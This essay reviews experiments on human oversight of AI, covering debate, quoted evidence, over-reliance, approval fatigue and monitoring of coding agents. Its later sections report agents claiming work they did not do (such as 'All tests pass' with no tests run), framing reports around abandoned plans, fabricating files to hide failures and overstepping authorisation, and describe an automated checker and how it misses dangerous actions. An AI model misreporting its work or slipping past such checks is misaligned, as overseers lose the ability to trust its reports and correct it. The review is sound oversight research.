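Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Like evaluative AI, debate doesn't recommend one answer. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that each AI will expose the flaws in the other's argument, so the person doesn't have to find them alone.

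In the fact-checking experiment, debate didn't clearly help people when the AI's usual verdict was right or clearly hurt them when it was wrong. The debate group had the lowest overall score of the ten groups, significantly below the group with the evidence.

This was a weak test of debate. Both sides argued at the same time, so neither could answer the other, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. The debate was also twice as long as the next longest form of help, and people may have ignored it. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text the judge cannot read, and that extra rounds add little.

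A single output with reasoning and judgements led people to miss errors, but two outputs with opposite judgements did not clearly do so. Seeing a competent argument for the other answer may make people less inclined to accept the first one, even if it doesn't help them choose between the two.

### What changed once people had practised

Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of workers again, in four groups averaging 471 people. By then, many had practised on this task or similar ones. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided people were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave and slightly better than the earlier group that had the evidence.

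Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on these sentences. The full output with judgements and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. The same output without the confidence score also seemed to lower accuracy, but that could have been due to chance.

People with practice can probably find most of the useful pages themselves, so the AI's quotations add little. But seeing the AI's verdict can still lead them to abandon a right answer. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker workers leaving, which would affect the results in much the same way because those who remained would need less help.

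Help that works for new staff may become useless or harmful as they improve. An organisation that tests a review tool only in its first month could miss this change. Comparing staff's work with and without the tool every few months would reveal it.

The drop applies only to the difficult sentences. Over all 1,918 sentences, practised people with AI help were still more accurate than those without it, because the AI was right on most of the other sentences.

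### Candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks

Shi and colleagues tested AI help on a wider range of oversight work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In one dataset, people decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. In others, they judged whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or guessed which of two AI replies a user had preferred. At least three people answered each question with each kind of help, and the researchers scored the most common answer.

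One form of assistance showed people three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence so that people would compare the options instead of accepting the AI's top answer.

The other kind split each question into subtasks. Gemini answered each subtask several times. If most of its answers agreed, it filled in the majority answer for the person to check and edit. Otherwise, it left the subtask for the person. Gemini then combined the answers into a final response, which the person reviewed.

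People caught far fewer AI errors with either kind of help. With the three candidates, they caught 20.6% of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors (about 280), down from 36.7% (about 500). With the subtasks, their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Most of this does not show in the overall scores. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed with the candidates and rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with the subtasks.

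Listing alternatives did little to make people choose them. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Nothing on the screen marked the favourite, but the reasons may have revealed it, since an AI probably writes a more convincing case for its favourite.

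The subtasks often left people with little to do but review the AI's work. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank.

Filled-in answers can mislead people, as they did on one question. A user had asked an AI about the harmful effects of music on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these effects resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, and all three unaided people also chose it. In the subtasks, Gemini noted that the user's message did not mention a movie and concluded that the reply contained an irrelevant reference. All three people who saw the subtasks chose the other reply.

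Gemini was right that the message on the screen did not mention a movie, but the researchers had left out the earlier conversation, where the user may have mentioned one. Although each filled-in answer looked like a small fact about the situation, together the answers led people to a conclusion almost as directly as a verdict would have.

Both methods showed people the AI's answers, so neither tested map-like output. The results count against these kinds of directive help, but they don't show whether giving people evidence would have worked better on the same questions.

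### How far to trust the drop in error-catching

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, because their records do not show that people were assigned to groups at random. On each dataset, different people worked with each kind of help, and some groups were very small. For the household robot, accuracy on unsafe plans was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with the candidates and 84.9% with the subtasks. But only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, compared with 21 and 43 in the other groups, so a few unusually careful people could account for much of the difference.

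The effects also varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but the three candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that call for a web search. The AI that supplied the candidates could not search the web, so many of its suggestions were probably wrong, and some people may have picked one instead of looking for the answer.

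The researchers counted a question as an AI error if the model got it wrong when answering separately, with web search available on some datasets. The help people saw came from another run and may have contained a different answer. The drop in the error-catching rate from 36.7% to 20.6% therefore measures the change in how often people fixed the model's usual errors, and only roughly how often they rejected a wrong suggestion on the screen.

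Small differences in data collection can distort results like these. At first, one dataset had about seven unaided answers per question but only about three from people with help. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so unaided people looked better than they were. The software had also discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made the subtasks look more useful. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems, and any organisation comparing its own review tools should look for similar ones.

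### When a suggestion makes checking easier

An earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues gave people two candidate answers instead of three. It focused on questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was uncertain, so the model's suggestions were often wrong. On the 46 test questions that the model got right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

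Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, because the suggestions clearly helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. But they did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, so this was not over-reliance if the term means doing worse with the AI than without it.

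This differs from what Shi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the questions were so hard that unaided people caught fewer than one in five of the AI's errors, so their catch rate could not fall much further. A wrong suggestion can also be useful if it is close to the truth. Xu and colleagues found that people could often check and correct such suggestions.

The researchers' reading of individual questions suggests that AI help works best when it makes an answer easier to check. When a question was about a long text, a suggestion gave people something specific to look for. When reviewing transcripts of AI assistants, people sometimes dismissed deceptive behaviour as harmless until the AI's suggestion made them look again. Suggestions did more harm on tedious tasks, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, where people used them to avoid doing the work.

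With subtasks, the final answers were wrong on all 17 deception questions in the test. People had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation instead. If the assistant had been giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening. Seventeen questions is a small sample, but the reason for the failure is clear. People who answer only the AI's questions can miss a problem that the AI never asked about.

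### Adding reasons to a verdict and evidence

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone saw the AI's verdicts and could open the evidence. Adding reasons for the verdicts made no clear difference to how often people accepted them. People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts, about twice the rate for incorrect ones.

People reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52% and the verdict in 41%. Some found that comparing the explanation with the evidence exposed faults in the AI's reasoning. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it and less likely to use the evidence.

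These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found that combining evidence, reasoning and judgements did the most harm. But Warren and colleagues showed every group the verdict, so their experiment could not show whether the verdict made people miss errors. Each person also saw only eight claims, four with a wrong verdict, so a moderate effect of the explanations could have gone unnoticed.

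The two experiments also measured different decisions. Jain and colleagues asked participants whether a sentence was accurate. Warren and colleagues asked theirs whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, so a participant could reject a wrong verdict without working out the right answer. Rejecting the verdict may be enough in oversight if someone else can investigate.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

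AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they need to investigate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI would usually get them wrong.

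In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for AI advice. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while people's average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

In that experiment, the researchers paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. People with access to AI then asked for its advice slightly less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people who had the same incentives but no AI.

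Reminding people of the payments before each question helped a little. In that experiment, people declined 8% of the time with AI and 41% without it. A final experiment displayed the advice automatically. Without payments, people declined 1% of the time with the advice and 35% without it. Having to ask for advice therefore seems to offer little more protection than seeing it automatically.

The experiments used trivia questions with small payments, and the AI was wrong far more often than the tools organisations normally buy. Professionals who have seen their tool make mistakes might be more cautious. None of the experiments showed people evidence without an answer. People might then be more willing to say that a quotation doesn't settle the question.

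Many tests of AI help would miss this effect. Jain and colleagues let people choose "can't confidently assess" but counted that choice as wrong. A test of a review tool should record both how often people give the right answer and how often they ask for help on the AI's errors.

### How large the advantage of evidence is

The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no help. The starting points and questions differ between experiments, so a larger number does not necessarily mean better help.

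| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements (Jain and colleagues) | +14.7 | about −16.5 |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Subtasks, unsure ones left to the person (Xu and colleagues) | −7.7, not significant | +1.2, not significant |
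| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks, mostly pre-filled (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Across the experiments, showing people the AI's answers helped mainly when those answers were right. When the answers were wrong, the harm ranged from none to a loss of about 16 points. Even quoted evidence helped more when the AI was right, but it had the advantage of not clearly reducing the number of errors people caught.

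The estimated gain of 2.5 points is imprecise because each group had about 70 people. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. This is good evidence that quotations did less damage than a verdict with reasons, but very weak evidence that they helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

People's accuracy was 6.7 points higher with the verdict and reasons than with the quotations when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong. By the break-even calculation used for direct answers, the verdict with reasons gives higher average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and these effects stayed the same, quotations would be better only if a missed error did more than about seven times as much harm as a lost correct answer. Many oversight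 tasks meet that condition, though some, such as checking the spelling of street names, do not.

Evidence makes more sense for cases where the stakes are high or the AI is unreliable than as the default for every case. In the data from Jain and colleagues, some forms of help that were more directive did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, as one would expect if the AI was usually right about them.

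### Beyond fact-checking

The result for quoted evidence comes from one research team and one kind of task, fact-checking, which suits this approach unusually well. The evidence exists outside the AI, often fits in a few sentences, and makes sense to an ordinary reader. A program can also check that the quotations are real.

Code review shares some of these features. A tool can show a programmer the lines that changed and the test results, and software can confirm that both are genuine. But the programmer needs much more skill to interpret them than a fact-checker needs to read a paragraph. The flight-planning and floor-plan experiments suggest that people who cannot read a display well may gain little from it.

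In other tasks, no short piece of evidence can show which answer is right. For example, whether one reply is kinder than another depends partly on the person who receives it. A quotation can remind an overseer what someone wrote, but she may need more of the surrounding conversation to decide how to weigh it, as the question about the movie suggests.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the errors that matter most, which are those an AI makes with high confidence. In their second wave, Jain and colleagues tested help only on sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. When an AI is confidently wrong, its searches may have found several sources with the same mistake, and the quotations could then be as misleading as a verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence without a verdict on these cases.

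Most participants in these experiments were online workers without specialist training, and the evidence stopped helping once they had practised. Experienced auditors or radiologists might respond more like the practised group. If so, the main benefit of showing them evidence would be to avoid the harm done by verdicts. Newer AI systems could shift these results in either direction, because they may find better evidence but also write more convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

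A particularly useful next test would use long records of an AI agent's actions. An overseer can't read thousands of steps, so the AI would have to select some to show her. In fact-checking, she can search the web for anything the AI left out, but with an agent, she may not know which missing steps to ask for.

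## Whether an overview written by the AI can be relied on

An AI that picks out evidence for an overseer can leave out the one fact that shows it is wrong. Suppose a bank asks an AI to read a 60-page building survey and say whether a house needs major repairs. On page 41, the surveyor writes that the roof timbers are rotten. The AI answers that the house needs no major repairs, and a loan officer checks this answer against the AI's own overview of the survey.

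How much the overview helps the overseer depends on why the AI went wrong. If the AI read page 41 but treated the rotten timbers reported there as a minor repair, its overview may well mention them, and she can disagree. If it overlooked page 41, the timbers will be missing from both the answer and the overview, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. This is the most serious objection to map-like output, because the overseer can think the case through for herself and still repeat the AI's mistake.

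### Omission, framing and false content

The overview could mislead her by leaving the timbers out (omission), listing them under "routine maintenance" (framing), or stating that the surveyor found the roof sound (false content). Verbatim quotations and links expose some of these faults better than others.

| Fault | What a verbatim quotation does | What a link to the source does |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Exposes it if she compares the claim with the quotation | Exposes it if she opens the page |
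| Framing | Helps if the quotation includes the words that matter | Helps more, because she can read the surrounding text |
| Omission | Nothing | Very little, because no link leads to the missing page |

Even a genuine quotation can mislead the loan officer. If the AI accurately quotes "The roof tiles are in good order" from page 40, she would have no reason to read the next page.

All three faults seem to occur in AI agents' reports on their own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. They compared each agent's final report with the log of its actions that the surrounding software records automatically.

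The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to about 9% of the actions. This figure overstates the omissions because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I read all the configuration files" would count as covering only one action. A useful report also has to be much shorter than the log, so whether it leaves out anything important matters more than how many actions it covers. The study did not measure whether the reports left out anything important.

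The evidence on framing is more worrying. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the steps in its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report cannot be closer to the plan than to the log. But after the largest departures, reports were typically closer to the abandoned plan than to the log, which the measure does not guarantee.

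Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 claims by hand and found no action in the log to support 63 of them. The 99 came from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so 63 in 99 is not an estimate of the rate of unsupported claims in reports generally. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Requiring a link to the test run would have helped here, because the agent would have had no run to link to.

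### How a shared fault lowers the chance of catching an error

The loan officer can catch the mistake about the house in two ways. She may know that houses of that age and type often have rotten timbers, or she may see the timbers in the overview. Let:

- b = the chance that she catches the error from her own knowledge
- s = the chance that the overview includes the contrary fact
- d = the chance that she notices the fact and understands what it means, if it is there

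She misses the error only if both ways fail, so her chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − s × d). The table gives this chance for some invented values.

| Situation | b | s | d | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overview often includes the contrary fact | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 51% |
| The fault that caused the error usually removes the fact too | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 33.5% |
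| The overseer knows less about houses | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 37% |
| She knows less and the fact is usually missing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.5% |
| She is tired and skims | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | about 34% |

Without any overview, she would catch the error 30% of the time, so an overview that shares the AI's fault adds only 3.5 percentage points. Even that gain assumes that the overview doesn't reassure her. If a tidy page with no mention of the roof made her less suspicious, and b fell from 0.3 to below about 0.26, she would do better with no overview.

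The formula also holds only if the two ways of catching the error are independent. It probably overstates her chance, because someone who knows old houses is more likely both to suspect the timbers and to notice them on the page. In the first row, where each way works 30% of the time, her chance is 51% if the two are independent, but it would be 30% if they always worked in the same cases and 60% if they never did.

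### Agents that work for hours

Long-running agents can lower all three numbers. A programmer who returns after an agent has worked for hours knows less about the code because she did not write it. An overview of a fixed length covers a smaller share of what happened when the agent has done more work. If the agent has interrupted her with questions all day, she may no longer read them carefully.

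For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Few watched an agent while it worked. Several reviewed its plan and assumed it had followed the plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One read and approved every line, at least for serious work. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are.

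One developer asked the agent to trace how data moved through its changes and draw a diagram, then used it to check that the main components were in place and properly connected. An overview like this probably makes a large change much easier to review. But if the agent had forgotten a component, the diagram might have omitted it too.

A plan is also an unreliable guide to what an agent did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents skipped an average of about 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan, so these departures were not necessarily faults. But a developer who has read only the plan won't know which steps the agent skipped or what it did instead.

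### Do agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build and use agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Repeated requests for approval tire people until they stop paying attention. Agents' activity logs are too long and grow too fast to follow, so developers take shortcuts such as trusting the agent's plan. If companies then train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

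Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so it reports no new experiments, and the evidence it cites is stronger for some of these steps than for others. The claim about plans rests on the 17 interviews, which Passi helped to conduct. The feedback into training is a prediction, which they call "potential". They cite research showing that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them too readily, which makes the prediction plausible, but they cite no case of an agent that learned to exploit tired reviewers. Their broader claim that overseers lose skill draws partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which had no comparison group.

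The best evidence is for approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

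Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. People who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Even with these reservations, 86% is a very high approval rate for commands that anyone reading carefully should have refused.

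Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. They probably rejected some because they changed their minds or as a matter of taste. But the contrast suggests that people may pay more attention to one description of a whole task than to dozens of separate commands, which is encouraging for overviews.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the hope that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether they can, since it tested people in single sessions.

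Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but reply that a tired person won't make good use of them. They want organisations to provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks, let people review related changes together, and use judge-first procedures. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers notice, and checking agents' summaries against the raw logs. Researchers have tested some of these ideas in other settings, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the full combination on people who oversee agents.

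Overseers have more reason to check summaries if agents sometimes hide their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents fabricated files or quietly substituted one source for another when they could not do what the user had asked. An agent that hid such a failure would also leave the contrary fact out of its overview. In the formula, s would then be close to zero, and the overseer would have to rely on her own knowledge or another source.

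### Overviews from a separate source

The simplest separate source is ordinary software, which can list the files an agent changed, the tests it ran and the time it used without asking the agent. Ecological interface design uses readings like these to show when a system has broken a constraint. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a similar display for agents' reports that would mark any claim of success with no matching check in the log, but they have not built or tested it.

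Matching claims to actions is difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the 99 claims they had checked by hand. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which they had found no support, so an overseer who relied on it would have missed more than half of them. A more capable model might do better, but an organisation should compare any such checker's judgements with human ones before trusting it.

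A second AI may also be less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes if it doesn't read the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. It does not see the agent's messages or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, because the agent might then persuade it that a dangerous action was safe. The checker did worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised when Anthropic let it see this material.

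The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the paid testers. On a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Its design also prevents it from checking whether an agent that cancels a job looked up the job's number or made it up.

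This system decides whether to allow actions and does not write overviews. An AI that writes overviews could be restricted in the same way, describing an agent's work from the log without first reading the agent's account of it. Anthropic's tests make this a reasonable idea, but they don't show whether it would help an overseer catch more errors.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tested a tool that comes closer to a separate overview. A separate model reads the log of a web-search agent's work, picks out the pages that mattered for the answer and highlights the relevant parts. Across 96 tasks, it found 86% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary for tracing the answer, and 80% of the pages it picked were ones the researchers had chosen.

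The tool could only use pages that the agent had visited, so it couldn't show the right answer if the agent never opened the page containing it. The separate model also read the agent's reasoning and final answer, so the agent's framing could still have influenced what the model selected. This kind of overview should therefore help most when the agent saw a fact that contradicted its answer but misread or ignored it.

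### Looking beyond what the AI selected

An overseer can make up for some omissions by searching for information herself. In the fact-checking experiments where quoted evidence did best, people could also search the web. If the loan officer has a 20% chance of finding the rotten timbers by leafing through the survey, independently of everything else, her chance of catching the error in the second row of the table rises from 33.5% to about 47%.

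Zhang and colleagues designed their tool to open each page as a live website, with the agent's searches and filters already applied. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park, a separate city. A screenshot would show only the Highland Park results. On the live page, the user can correct the location and see what the agent should have found.

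In a test of the tool, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. Each person used the tool for four answers and an ordinary chat interface with links for the other four, and could see the full log in both. When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 attempts with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

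The tool saved time, but there is no good evidence that it helped people catch more errors. People stayed inside the tool in half of the attempts that ended in a right answer. With the ordinary interface, they almost always went to an outside browser, and some redid the whole task. Part of the time saved therefore came from less independent searching, which could be a problem when the tool has picked the wrong pages.

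Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people struggle to notice what an agent has left out. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on a web agent called Magentic-UI. In the first, people asked the agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. For six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six noticed.

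In the second study, the researchers compared different summaries of the agent's work, including a flowchart of its steps. Another summary listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made, such as that a family wanted no guest passes. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the list. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process easy to see without showing whether the agent carried out each step properly.

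A list of assumptions partly addresses omissions, because it shows the overseer where the agent made a choice without asking her. But it can include only the assumptions that someone has identified. When the list was short or empty, two participants in the third study suspected that details were missing.

That study combined the list with links to the agent's log, screenshots and websites. People spotted wrong answers in 230 seconds with this display, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77%, up from 73%, but that difference is too small to mean much in a group of 12. When people wrongly accepted an answer, however, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

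The ticks may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand but based it on the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. The answer and the overview then contained the same error, as with the rotten timbers.

Participants recognised the limits of what they could check. One reported being able to check particular facts but having to trust that the agent's search was complete. In the second study, another complained that citations keep people on the path the agent took, when they might want to compare other sources.

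### Maps that people write themselves

Overseers can also write the overview themselves and have the AI help them keep it up to date. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a tool that does this for a codebase, the full set of files that make up a program. Developers place landmarks on a map, link them, and write short tours that explain why the program works as it does. A landmark can be, for example, a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code or an unanswered question.

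The AI compares this map with the code and recent changes, points out descriptions that no longer match, and suggests what to add. It then asks the developer to explain the decision in her own words. It drafts text only on request and cannot edit the map, so an error in the agent's code doesn't automatically spread to the map. Writing the map may also teach the developer things that help her catch errors later. What she learns would raise b in the formula, even when she reviews work that has no overview.

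So far, the only evidence for the idea is Storey's own experience of using the tool for six months while developing it. One evening, she made more than 20 sets of changes with AI help and recorded none of them on the map. The next day, the AI found that one of the changes contradicted a design decision still marked as current on the map. A new colleague relying on the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

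The case shows that a map written by a person can also be wrong, and that AI can help find the errors. But it is a single success, and Storey doesn't report how many outdated descriptions the AI missed. An overseer who waits for the AI to flag problems would again depend on its judgement. Storey plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both, and to test whether the tours help developers understand a program and predict how it will behave.

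*MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025), a small study of online meetings, gives some support to the idea that making a map helps people understand. Ten pairs of people discussed a problem while an AI summarised what they said. In one version, they arranged the AI's summaries into a map themselves, and in the other, the AI drew a map that they could edit. People reported that building the map helped them understand the discussion better, while the AI's map took less effort. They were also less tolerant of the AI's errors when they felt responsible for the finished map. These findings are mostly self-reports, which are weak evidence of learning.

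Writing a map also takes time that few teams will spend on every change. Storey found recording her decisions tedious even with the AI's help, and she put off writing up the contradictory one for several days. But the notes helped her resume the work some weeks later, so the effort is easiest to justify for programs a team expects to maintain for a long time.
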